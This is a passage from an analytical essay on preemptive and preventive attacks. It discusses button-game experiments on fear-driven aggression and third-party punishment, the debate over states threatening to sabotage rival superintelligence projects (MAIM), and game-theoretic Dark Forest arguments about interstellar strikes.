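In both of these games, the declining player can gain from attacking and cannot itself be attacked. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) studied the opposite case in *Preemptive strike*. In their game, two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and can push a button within 60 seconds. If neither pushes it, both keep their money. Whoever pushes first pays 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer push. A player who cares only about money and is sure the other won't push has no reason to push.

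Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) report in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* that about half of players pushed a button to attack the other player when both could push it, but only 1 of 26 did when the other player could not. Players acting out of spite should have attacked at least as readily when the other player could not respond, so almost all the attacks seem to have come from fear of being attacked.

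That fear can be reasonable. Suppose a player thinks the other will push with probability q, and that each is equally likely to be first if both push. Holding back yields 1,500 yen if the other holds back and 500 if not. Pushing yields 1,400 if the other holds back and, if both push, an average of 950. Pushing is better if

450q > 100(1 − q)

which is true once q is above 18 per cent. Since about half the players did push, a player who guessed this correctly would have earned more by pushing too.

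Later experiments changed the amounts. The break-even column below uses the same calculation.

| Experiment | Players or pairs of opponents | Starting money | Loss if attacked | Break-even chance that the other will push | Pushed the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study, both could push | 32 players | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | About 50% |
| 2013, second study | 132 players | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | 30% |
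| 2016, one person against another | 50 players | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 176 players | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the 2017 study, a player who knew the true rate of attack would have done better to hold back, and in the 2016 study the choice would have made almost no difference. By the test of risk dominance described earlier, which assumes that the other side is equally likely to attack or not, peace should have failed in all four studies. But in three of them most players held back, so people seem to trust strangers somewhat more than the test assumes.

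The 2017 experiment suggests that people attack more when they have more to lose. Across the four studies, attack rates follow the share of their money that players could lose more closely than the amount in yen. The rate was lowest when an attack took half the victim's money and higher when it took two-thirds or four-fifths. But no experiment in this series varied only the loss, and the 2016 players also had five minutes to think before they could push.

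Players in the 2017 experiment also answered questions about their motives after the game. Of the 34 who pushed, 17 said they would be happier with mutual restraint than with a successful attack, and only 5 said the opposite. Those who pushed also said they had worried more beforehand that the other player would push first. Because they were explaining a choice they had already made, some may have reported fear because it seemed more respectable than spite.

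Men pushed in 30 per cent of cases and women in about 5 per cent, a difference that the 2013 studies had not clearly found. Being in the same group as the opponent made no difference, but the groups were based only on whether people preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Real rivalries can matter more, as in a later version of the game, where Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots.

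### Strong groups and weak individuals

The stronger party can also be the frightened one. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play as individuals or in groups of three. Groups attacked individuals roughly twice as often as individuals attacked each other, while individuals attacked groups about as often as they attacked other individuals. The researchers had expected people to fear groups most and so attack them more often.

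Each member of a group stood to lose 400 yen, so a successful attack cost the group 1,200 yen but cost a lone opponent only 400. The group may have felt that it had more to lose. Mifune and colleagues also suggest that groups expected a lone opponent to be frightened and therefore likely to attack. If so, the groups attacked because they wrongly believed their opponents were afraid. The experiment did not measure these expectations.

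The experiment in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) more closely resembled destroying a rival. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses all its earnings, will earn much less in future and can no longer deactivate the attacker. The study found no sign that players were purely nasty, but they strongly feared that their opponents were. Mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

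### Observers who pay to punish

In all these games, only the players could hurt each other. Another line of research adds an uninvolved observer but replaces the attack with an unfair division of money. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher did this in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). One player had 100 points and could give some of them to a second player, who had none. An observer with 50 points could then spend some to punish the first player, who lost three points for each one spent.

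Almost two-thirds of the observers punished players who gave away less than half, although a selfish observer would never punish because punishing gains it nothing. They punished more when the division was more unequal. Observers spent about 14 points on average to punish a player who gave nothing, which took about 42 points from that player. The player still ended up with about 58 points, compared with 50 for one who shared equally. In the comparison G > C + p × L, the gain G was 50, C was zero and the expected punishment p × L was about 42, so the offence was still profitable.

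Fehr and Fischbacher also found that victims punish much more strongly than outsiders do. This makes an attack that destroys its victim harder to deter, since the attack removes the party most willing to retaliate and leaves punishment to outsiders.

Even this estimate of outsiders' willingness to punish may be too high, because the observers chose their response to each possible division before learning which one had occurred. Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough tried to remove such features of the design in *Do humans really punish altruistically?* (2013). In their experiment, victims of unfair treatment punished the offender but witnesses did not. The researchers also found that people may be bad at predicting how they would feel as witnesses. An observer may therefore sincerely threaten punishment and then lose interest in carrying it out.

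Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), found some willingness to punish among observers in all 15 populations they studied, but the amount varied widely between populations. These experiments had a single observer, who could not leave the punishing to someone else.

### Adding an observer to a first strike

None of the first-strike experiments above lets an outsider punish the attacker. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, added punishment to a group version of the button game. Song describes punishment, like leadership, as a characteristic of real-life groups. This description suggests discipline within a group more than a response from outside.

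The button game shows why an outside observer might be especially useful when both sides are afraid. Suppose an observer imposes an expected loss of 300 yen on whoever pushes first in the 2013 game. Pushing would yield 1,100 yen against a player who holds back and an average of 800 if both push. A player would do better on average by pushing only if the chance of being attacked were above 57 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without the penalty. Each player would also know that the other faced the same penalty, and so would have less reason to expect an attack.

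The benefit would be smaller in the Nanjing game, where the declining player does not have to fear an attack. An experiment could add a paid observer to the Nanjing game to measure how often observers punish a declining player for fighting, and whether they sympathise with it because it is about to lose its advantage.

### Small stakes and second chances

In the basic Nanjing game, attacking gained a player 1 token more than the best peace could offer. That token was worth about three US cents, so it is not surprising that fairness, caution or boredom sometimes outweighed it. Larger stakes would make war more frightening, but they would also give each side more reason to fear being attacked first, so they would not necessarily make people more peaceful.

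The experiments also give players practice that a state's leader would not have. In both Tingley's experiment and the Nanjing game with the highest cost of fighting, students' choices moved closer to the theory's predictions as they gained experience. A government deciding whether to destroy a rival for good may get only one attempt, so the choices of inexperienced players may be a better guide to what it would do.

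Nobody in these games could destroy another person's life or country. A student who lost a fight in Nanjing started the next round with a new endowment, and even in the game with "deactivation" the victim lost only money. The Nanjing instructions referred to accepting or rejecting an offer, and the 2017 instructions avoided words such as "attack". Limited losses and neutral wording help researchers isolate the effect of the payoffs, but they remove much of the moral resistance people might feel to killing a rival and probably weaken observers' anger. Such experiments could therefore underestimate both attackers' restraint and outsiders' willingness to punish them.

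Political leaders and soldiers may also behave differently from students. Tingley argues that experienced decision-makers might attack more or less often overall, but sees no clear reason to expect them to respond less to a longer future. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between his two games, but it gives much less support for using 57 per cent, or any other rate in these experiments, to estimate how often a real dominant agent would strike.

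## Threats to sabotage rival AI projects

Most of the cases so far concern whether an early strike can be deterred. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the threat of an early strike as a deterrent. They argue that if one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and that a state that expects this has less reason to try. They call the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers.

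The concern is *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that end nuclear deterrence. In the terms used earlier, the country leading in AI is the rising state, and its rivals are declining states, even if they are its military equals today. Sabotage by these rivals would be preventive, though supporters of MAIM often call it preemptive. The leader could promise not to exploit its advantage, but the commitment problem makes that promise hard to believe.

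MAIM works like the threat that keeps a rising state from arming in the open, and it needs four things:

- rivals can see how far a project has got;
- both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack;
- an attack would set the project back for long enough to matter;
- an attack would not lead to a general war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will threaten sabotage by default. They say they are not calling for attacks, but want to make those threats more predictable. Their proposals include clearer limits, mutual inspection and a ladder of responses that starts with mild interference. They also propose that several states eventually share control of off-switches.

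### Seeing a project and agreeing on a limit

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies the central assumption that outsiders can detect and stop AI progress at some level, and that stopping it there would prevent smarter-than-human AI. RAND researchers doubt the first part. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument he made earlier with two RAND colleagues, that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

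Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that the inspections they propose would reduce it. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it also means that the deterrent works badly until inspections exist. Poor visibility doesn't necessarily make states hesitate, because a state may attack a rival it wrongly suspects of secretly arming.

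MAIM's supporters suggest setting the limit at an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits if this one turned out to be too late. Both sides rely on forecasts, since nobody has yet observed a recursion.

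A recursion may also have no clear beginning. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney points out that the leader could automate its research in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that limits don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because a company that automates a little more of its research may not think it is threatening anyone, whereas a state that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile.

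### Damage that lasts

Mazarr and his colleagues also think the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on a few very expensive sites and a fragile supply of hardware, and that protecting these would take time and money the leader would rather spend on the race. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Disabling one leading project is much easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry, but the country could then resume the work elsewhere.

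*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. For this reason, MAIM's supporters want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends that states disperse and protect their projects so that nobody can expect to gain from an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

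Whether states should make their projects resilient to sabotage depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If every state protected its projects well, nobody could stop a bid for dominance. Mazarr can accept this because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields, so no single step would give one state absolute power over the rest. If he is wrong, resilience would protect the project that rivals most need to stop.

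Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the state spends 10 on an attempt, and sabotage stops the attempt with probability 0.8. The state then gains 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average by trying and nothing by halting. In this invented example, sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter the state. If successful sabotage also started a conflict in which the state lost 40, a success rate of about 64 per cent would be enough. But the conflict would hurt the saboteur too, which makes the threat harder to believe.

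Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is useful even against a state that won't give up, because it can slow the state down, make it spend resources on protection, and steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the state continues anyway, its rivals learn how hostile it is. This argument supports sabotage more as a way to delay a rival than to deter it, and the target may respond by continuing in secret, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid.

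Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison partly weakens their case, because the risk of an attack did not stop Iran from enriching uranium.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming a war

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace between the nuclear powers rested on neither being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it misreads the other's actions.

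Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. It doesn't need attribution either, because a state that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, no matter who the saboteur would be. This argument seems right about the decision to start a project, but it doesn't cover what happens after an attack, when the victim may retaliate against the wrong state.

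The ladder of responses is their main safeguard against escalation. A saboteur that starts with mild interference shows that it is serious and leaves time to negotiate. Delaney agrees that this could communicate limits that nobody had set in advance, but he notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack may look more hostile than the attacker intended. Escalating in steps also takes time. If a recursion lasted only weeks, rivals might feel they had to skip the milder steps.

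### How likely the threats are

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Burdette and Demelash, which RAND later published under a slightly different title, sets out the variables that make a preventive war over AI more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI infers from it that experts who explain the technology's importance to leaders could be adding to the danger, because such a war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Burdette and RAND colleagues at the sceptical end of the debate about how likely a preventive war is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other end.

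Delaney gives rough estimates for a case in which the United States leads and China objects. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at 70 per cent. If China expected this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that such threats and attacks slow AI by six months or more. But the first two steps already include a delay of that length, and their product is 42 per cent, so the 25 per cent is better read as the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down.

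He gives three reasons for doubt. China might not expect to be at America's mercy, because even an early superintelligence might not be able to neutralise every nuclear weapon. It might also expect to catch up quickly, or fear that an attack on American soil would bring fierce retaliation.

Governments don't seem to be following this logic. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. By early October 2026, no government appeared to have publicly adopted MAIM or Mazarr's alternative, a formal pledge not to attack a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably say that intelligence services will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever the official policy. But secret preparations deter a rival only if the rival learns or guesses that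 they exist.

### Why aggressive leaders copy a promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as the leader, could convince its rivals that it would not use a *decisive strategic advantage* (a lasting ability to get its way against anyone) to threaten their survival. If rivals believed this, they would have less reason to attack first.

In their model, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader makes some commitment, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival attacks, each side loses c and the game ends. If the rival waits, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader gains V_D from exploiting it, while a restrained one gains nothing extra. In either case the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. If the leader does not exploit the advantage, both sides get zero.

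Suppose c is 20, V_D is 60 and V_B is 100, and the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive. The rival loses 40 on average if it waits and 20 if it attacks, so it attacks. It would wait only if it thought the chance of exploitation was at most c/V_B, which is 20 per cent here.

A promise alone doesn't change the rival's estimate of the leader's intentions. A restrained leader would make the promise to avoid losing 20, but an aggressive leader has even more reason to make it, since it would also gain 60. Spending money to prove good intentions works no better. The restrained leader would pay at most 20 to prevent an attack, while the aggressive one would pay up to 80 and could therefore match any payment the restrained leader would make.

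### Commitments that bind

The outcome changes if the leader is penalized only when it breaks its promise. Let m be the penalty for exploiting the advantage. An aggressive leader then gets 60 − m by exploiting it, so it refrains once m is at least V_D. Both kinds of leader agree to the penalty and neither exploits the advantage, so the rival can safely wait without learning which kind it faces.

For the commitment to separate the two kinds, an aggressive leader must also lose something by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it is more afraid that the rival will catch up. Call this loss r. Patell and Guest show that a restrained leader then commits and an aggressive one refuses if

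m ≥ V_D + c and r ≥ c

If r is 30 and m is 100, an aggressive leader that commits loses 30 if it holds back and 40 if it exploits its advantage. It loses only 20 if it is attacked now, so it refuses to commit.

| What the leader offers | Restrained leader gets if the rival waits | Aggressive leader gets if the rival waits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free promise | 0 | 60 | Both promise, and the rival attacks |
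| 15 spent in advance | −15 | 45 | The rival learns nothing and attacks |
| A penalty of 50 for exploiting | 0 | 10 | An aggressive leader would break its word, so the rival attacks |
| A penalty of 60 for exploiting | 0 | 0 | Both hold back, and there is peace, just |
| A penalty of 100, with r at 30 | 0 | −30 | Only the restrained leader commits, and the rival attacks the other |

A penalty that restrains both kinds of leader is more useful for avoiding war than one that only reveals which leaders are aggressive, because the rival attacks any leader that refuses to commit. If r were only 10, a penalty of 70 would be just enough to restrain both kinds, and the aggressive leader would accept it because losing 10 is better than losing 20. There would be no war, even though the rival would not learn which kind of leader it faced.

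A restrained leader might also turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival waits only if the chance of this is no more than c/V_B, again 20 per cent here. But the change matters only if the new leader would gain more from dominance than the penalty takes away. A penalty of 60 stops any leader who values dominance at 60, whenever they came to power, but not a successor who values it at 90.

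The hard part is finding a large enough penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefits, and a state with overwhelming power needs a good reputation abroad less. Patell and Guest suggest combining smaller measures, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI systems follow.

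These measures may be enough if the rival is also unsure whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks that such an advantage is possible with probability 0.8, that the leader would then get one with probability 0.8, and that the leader would exploit it with probability 0.4. The overall chance of exploitation is about 0.26, so the rival attacks. If modest evidence of restraint lowers the 0.4 to 0.3, the overall chance drops to about 0.19 and the rival waits.

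### What other states could add

Outside states could threaten to punish sabotage, but they would first have to decide who the aggressor was. The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state seeking dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence. They also expect the leader's own allies to worry that people might lose control of the AI a recursion produces. Some observers might therefore quietly welcome sabotage, as one of Kissinger's aides saw benefits in a Soviet strike on China.

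If outside states reliably punished saboteurs, they would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on. They could strengthen it by instead penalising states that race to superintelligence. In the example where trying for superintelligence was worth 10 on average, an expected penalty of just over 10 would make halting the better choice.

Some rival states might sabotage a leading AI project themselves. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to do so than China, because Russia can't compete in AI. The leader in AI would then have to reassure every rival able to attack, including the most suspicious one. The rivals might also wait for each other to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma, since one successful attack would protect them all.

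Verification looks like a more promising role. Outsiders trusted by both sides could report on projects without passing their technical secrets to a competitor. Patell and Guest warn that this would be difficult, because inspectors would have to establish both what known systems can do and that no secret ones exist. Outside states could also help negotiate common limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states halt dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe uses of AI. Such an agreement would give a state that gave up the race some assurance that its rivals had done the same.

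A third state could also hold some of the leader's valuable assets in escrow, which the leader would forfeit if it broke its commitment. Patell and Guest suggest computer chips, which the leader could use remotely while they sat in a country it did not control. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. The assets might also matter less to the leader if AI made it much richer, and an aggressive leader might take them back by force. The holder could reduce the risk of seizure by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the leader would have to strike the holder and the victim at the same time.

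## Civilisations that detect each other across space

An attacker on Earth usually knows who might respond to a strike, even if it misjudges whether they will, but an attacker in space might not know that its observers exist. Nobody has detected another civilisation, so the arguments about interstellar strikes can't be tested against real cases. But they raise the problem of how an attacker should weigh punishment by observers it has never seen, which most of the earlier models leave out.

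### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known argument for striking comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*. The novel compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, each of whom keeps quiet and shoots anyone he finds. This is one proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many planets.

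The argument starts from two axioms. The first is that survival is every civilisation's first need, and the second is that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016), a blog post with a formal model, compares these axioms to economists' assumptions of utility maximisation and scarcity.

Ou (2026) points out in *Dark Forest Theory* that these axioms don't imply that anyone should attack. The novel's argument for attacking needs two further assumptions, which Mind Matters (2021) describes. The first is the *chain of suspicion*: a civilisation can't tell whether its neighbour is benevolent, whether the neighbour considers it benevolent, and so on. The second is the *technological explosion*: a primitive civilisation may quickly overtake a more advanced one. Under these assumptions, even a benevolent civilisation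 might attack first.

The two assumptions give different motives for attacking. The chain of suspicion leads to a preemptive strike, because each side fears that the other is about to attack. The technological explosion leads to a preventive strike, because a harmless neighbour may not stay harmless. A peace agreement would also face the commitment problem, because nobody could enforce it.

*Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* adds that the argument depends on the speed of light, because cooperation might be easy enough to last if civilisations could talk and travel quickly. Travelling near the speed of light can also make a rival seem to rise suddenly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a ship moving so fast that time aboard slows about ten-thousandfold. If it were heading towards Earth, its crew would see humanity go from hunting and gathering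 to launching interstellar probes in less than a year. Such travellers would have a strong reason to hide, or to destroy possible rivals before they developed.

### Fear without a common language

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, reach a similar conclusion without the novel's axioms. They start from the philosophical view that words get their meaning from how people use them in context, which implies that someone can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do. Civilisations that exchange signals over many years would have no shared context, so they could not understand each other well enough to offer reassurance.

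They then apply a two-player game of the Cold War to first contact. Peace would be better for both sides, but war is risk-dominant, meaning that attacking is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not. They call this a *Hobbesian trap*, in which fear leads both sides into a war that neither wants. They conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to humanity's survival, and that spreading the location of another civilisation would be dangerous. But they stop short of advising an attack, a conclusion they say "might be premature", as quoted in *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a preprint that reviews sixteen treatments of such decisions.

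Even odds represent ignorance, and real players may be more trusting. In most of the button experiments described earlier, the majority of players held back even though attacking was the better choice by the same test. But those players shared a species and usually a culture, so their restraint is weak evidence of how aliens would behave.

A civilisation might be able to convey a simple message such as "I am not a threat" without a full translation. But an aggressor would gain from sending the same message, as with the free promises in Patell and Guest's model.

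### Simulating a rival that may overtake

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulate two civilisations whose technology grows along an S-shaped curve. As a civilisation advances, it can observe and attack over greater distances. At each step, one civilisation, chosen at random, can attack, hide its technology or do nothing. An attack destroys any weaker target within range.

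A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1 points, mainly because it has moral objections. In the main experiment, a strong civilisation believes that a weaker one may overtake it. The resulting attacks are preventive in the sense used here, although Kuusela and Roy call them pre-emptive.

A selfish strong civilisation always attacked. The behaviour of a weakly universalist one depended on how it expected its rival to act:

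| What the strong, weakly universalist civilisation believes about its rival | How often it attacks |
|---|---|
| It acts at random | More often as being overtaken seems more certain |
| It is rational and also weakly universalist | Never |
| It is rational, and equally likely to be selfish or weakly universalist | Up to about 23% of the time |

In the middle row, the strong civilisation has no reason to fear being overtaken. Its rival would gain nothing from attacking a civilisation that had become too weak to threaten it, and would lose 0.1 by doing so. In the last row, the strong civilisation no longer has that reassurance, and the weak civilisation tries to hide 30 to 50 per cent of the time, which it almost never did before. The 23 per cent figure has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so the simulation is better evidence that doubt about a rival's intentions can cause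 attacks than of how often it does.

This simulation doesn't include observers, but the moral cost of 0.1 indicates the effect they might have. A 10 per cent chance that an unseen civilisation would destroy any attacker would impose the same expected loss. If both civilisations knew of this risk, each would be less tempted to attack and would have less to fear from the other.

Kuusela and Roy also assume that each civilisation knows where the other is, that attacks arrive instantly and that a stronger attacker always succeeds. These assumptions remove most of what would make a real interstellar attack risky.

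### What an attacker can't be sure of

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) examines the risks and argues that a rational civilisation would usually avoid an unprovoked strike. A civilisation that nobody can hurt has no need to destroy a weaker one for its own safety. An attacker motivated by fear must therefore be vulnerable, perhaps because it lives on only one or a few worlds. Such a civilisation could easily see any starfaring neighbour as a threat. A 1,000-kilogram object travelling at half the speed of light carries energy equal to 3.33 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

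This does not yet show that the target could retaliate, because a preventive attacker fears what its target will be able to do later. But the target keeps developing while the attack is on its way. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average. Light from the target would take 200 years to reach the attacker, and an attack at nearly the speed of light would take another 200 to arrive, so the attacker's information would be 400 years old by the time the attack landed. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years.

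The technological explosion is also a reason not to strike, because a primitive civilisation that can become dangerous within a few centuries can do so before the attack reaches it. An attacker with forces already nearby would avoid most of this problem, but it would have had to place them there before it knew of any threat.

The attacker also has to judge how advanced its target is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes from their sails that the locals are no match for his galleon. An advanced civilisation might imitate a primitive one as bait, to find and destroy aggressive neighbours. This possibility could protect a civilisation that really is weak, because an attacker can't easily tell it from a decoy.

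A few survivors might be enough to undo the attacker's gain. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen puts it at little more than 700 years, but that would require growth of 2 per cent. Either period is short for a civilisation that attacked to make itself permanently safe. However, some survivors might prefer to stay quiet, since retaliating would reveal that they were still alive.

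### A one-in-five chance of punishment

Korhonen combines these difficulties in a single formula:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness responds)

To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all hard enough and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no other civilisation able and willing to respond. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of these four conditions, its chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is about 34 per cent.

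Korhonen compares this with the damage that has seemed enough to deter nuclear powers. One study of the United States and Russia treated the loss of any ten cities as an adequate deterrent. Even America's ten largest cities hold only about 8 per cent of its people. From such figures, he suggests that threatening 1 to 10 per cent of what an attacker has may be enough to deter it. If punishment meant total destruction, a 19 per cent chance of it would put the attacker's expected loss above that range.

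The 95 per cent figures are only an illustration, and the result depends on how the four conditions are related. Failures may tend to occur together, because poor intelligence could make an attacker miss both a hidden base and a hidden witness. The conditions also overlap, because an attacker can hardly destroy a target's ability to retaliate without finding and hitting the target.

| How the four 95% figures are read | Chance of punishment |
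|---|---|
| The conditions are independent | 18.5% |
| They always fail together | 5% |
| They never fail together | 20% |
| The figure for "destroyed" already includes finding and hitting the target | 9.8% |
| The conditions are independent, but a surviving victim retaliates only 36% of the time | 9.9% |

The probability in the last row comes from the starting case in the first section. Korhonen's formula leaves out that section's chain of steps and treats every incomplete attack as leading to punishment. His 19 per cent is therefore close to the highest chance of punishment that the assumed figures allow. An attacker could be much less than 95 per cent sure of each condition, which would raise the chance.

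The formula also omits the danger of waiting. If the attacker thinks that its rival, left alone, will destroy it with probability 0.3, a strike that carries a 0.19 chance of destruction would reduce its overall risk. Myerson identified the same problem in threats between states. Korhonen's argument works well for a civilisation that sees a small or distant danger, but less well for one that already accepts the Dark Forest argument and expects an attack.

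He draws partly on history to answer this. The United States was in a similar position before the Soviet Union had its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and some of its strategists called for a preventive war. It never started one, partly for moral and political reasons and partly because it lacked the forces to be sure of winning. Such moral reasons might not protect another species.

### Whether unseen witnesses would respond

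The fourth factor in the formula is the hardest to estimate. Korhonen argues that witnesses would treat any unprovoked attacker as a danger to themselves. He thinks many witnesses would probably be offshoots of the victim's species, or even of the attacker's. The attacker's relatives might fear it most, because they live on the same kinds of planet and could be caught up in any retaliation.

He also argues that an attacker can't easily escape both the victim and the witnesses. If civilisations are far apart, the victim has centuries to develop before the attack arrives. If they are close together, the victim has less time, but there are probably more witnesses.

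A civilisation that sees an attack may still choose not to act. Like the observers in earlier sections, it might doubt that it is next, leave the response to others or be glad that a possible rival is gone. Retaliation would also reveal its position. But even a small willingness to respond could matter if there are many witnesses. If 50 civilisations saw the attack and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of responding, the attacker would face a 39 per cent chance of a response from at least one.

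Unseen civilisations might also punish an attacker without caring about its victim. Chao Yu argues in *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), which Dam quotes, that an attacker can't be sure of escaping the notice of more advanced civilisations. A hunter who shoots a child in the forest may attract stronger hunters, who will search for the shooter. Yu's revised rule is therefore to stay hidden and reduce outside contact, instead of observing or eliminating other civilisations.

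This removes the usual doubt about whether observers would carry out a threat, because these observers attack anyone they find. It also means that the Dark Forest argument's own premise, that space is full of hostile civilisations, makes its advice to strike dangerous to follow. Noahpinion's *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* makes a related distinction between fearing "Space Hitler" and having a good reason to become him. But Yu's rule deters an attacker only if others could trace the strike to it, and the rule discourages friendly contact as much as war.

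Some formal models include this danger. Ou proves in his blog post that a striker's payoff falls as the number of third parties who might see the strike rises. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, find that staying hidden is always the best choice in a game where revealing one's position invites destruction. Another of their games is a volunteer's dilemma in which each potential attacker wants a newly discovered planet destroyed but would prefer that another attack it. This preference gives the planet little protection if an attacker loses little by attacking, because somebody will probably attack even in a very large group.

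A weak civilisation could also use these unseen hunters as a deterrent. In the trilogy, humans hold off the more advanced Trisolarans by threatening to broadcast the positions of both worlds, which would get both destroyed. Such a threat is quite believable against an attacker that means to exterminate humanity, because humans would have nothing left to lose. It is less believable against an attacker that demands less, because carrying out the threat would be worse for humans than giving in.

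### Safety in a crowd

In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that discovering a neighbouring civilisation would give humanity a reason to fear it less. Having one nearby would be a remarkable coincidence if civilisations were very rare, so the discovery would suggest that many others exist undetected. Since none of those has attacked humanity, something may be restraining them, and it may restrain the neighbour too.

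The first step, that finding a neighbour is evidence that civilisations are common, is convincing. Suppose humanity thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that civilisations are rare, in which case the odds of having a detectable neighbour are one in a hundred, and a 10 per cent chance that they are common, in which case a detectable neighbour is certain. After finding a neighbour, it should think there is a 92 per cent chance that they are common.

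The second step is weaker, because the others may not have noticed humanity, or their attack may still be on its way. Humanity's survival so far is also poor evidence of safety, because a civilisation that had already been destroyed could not consider the question. Jebari and Asker leave open what prevents attacks. If it is fear of being seen, that might not stop a neighbour that can hide where its strike came from.

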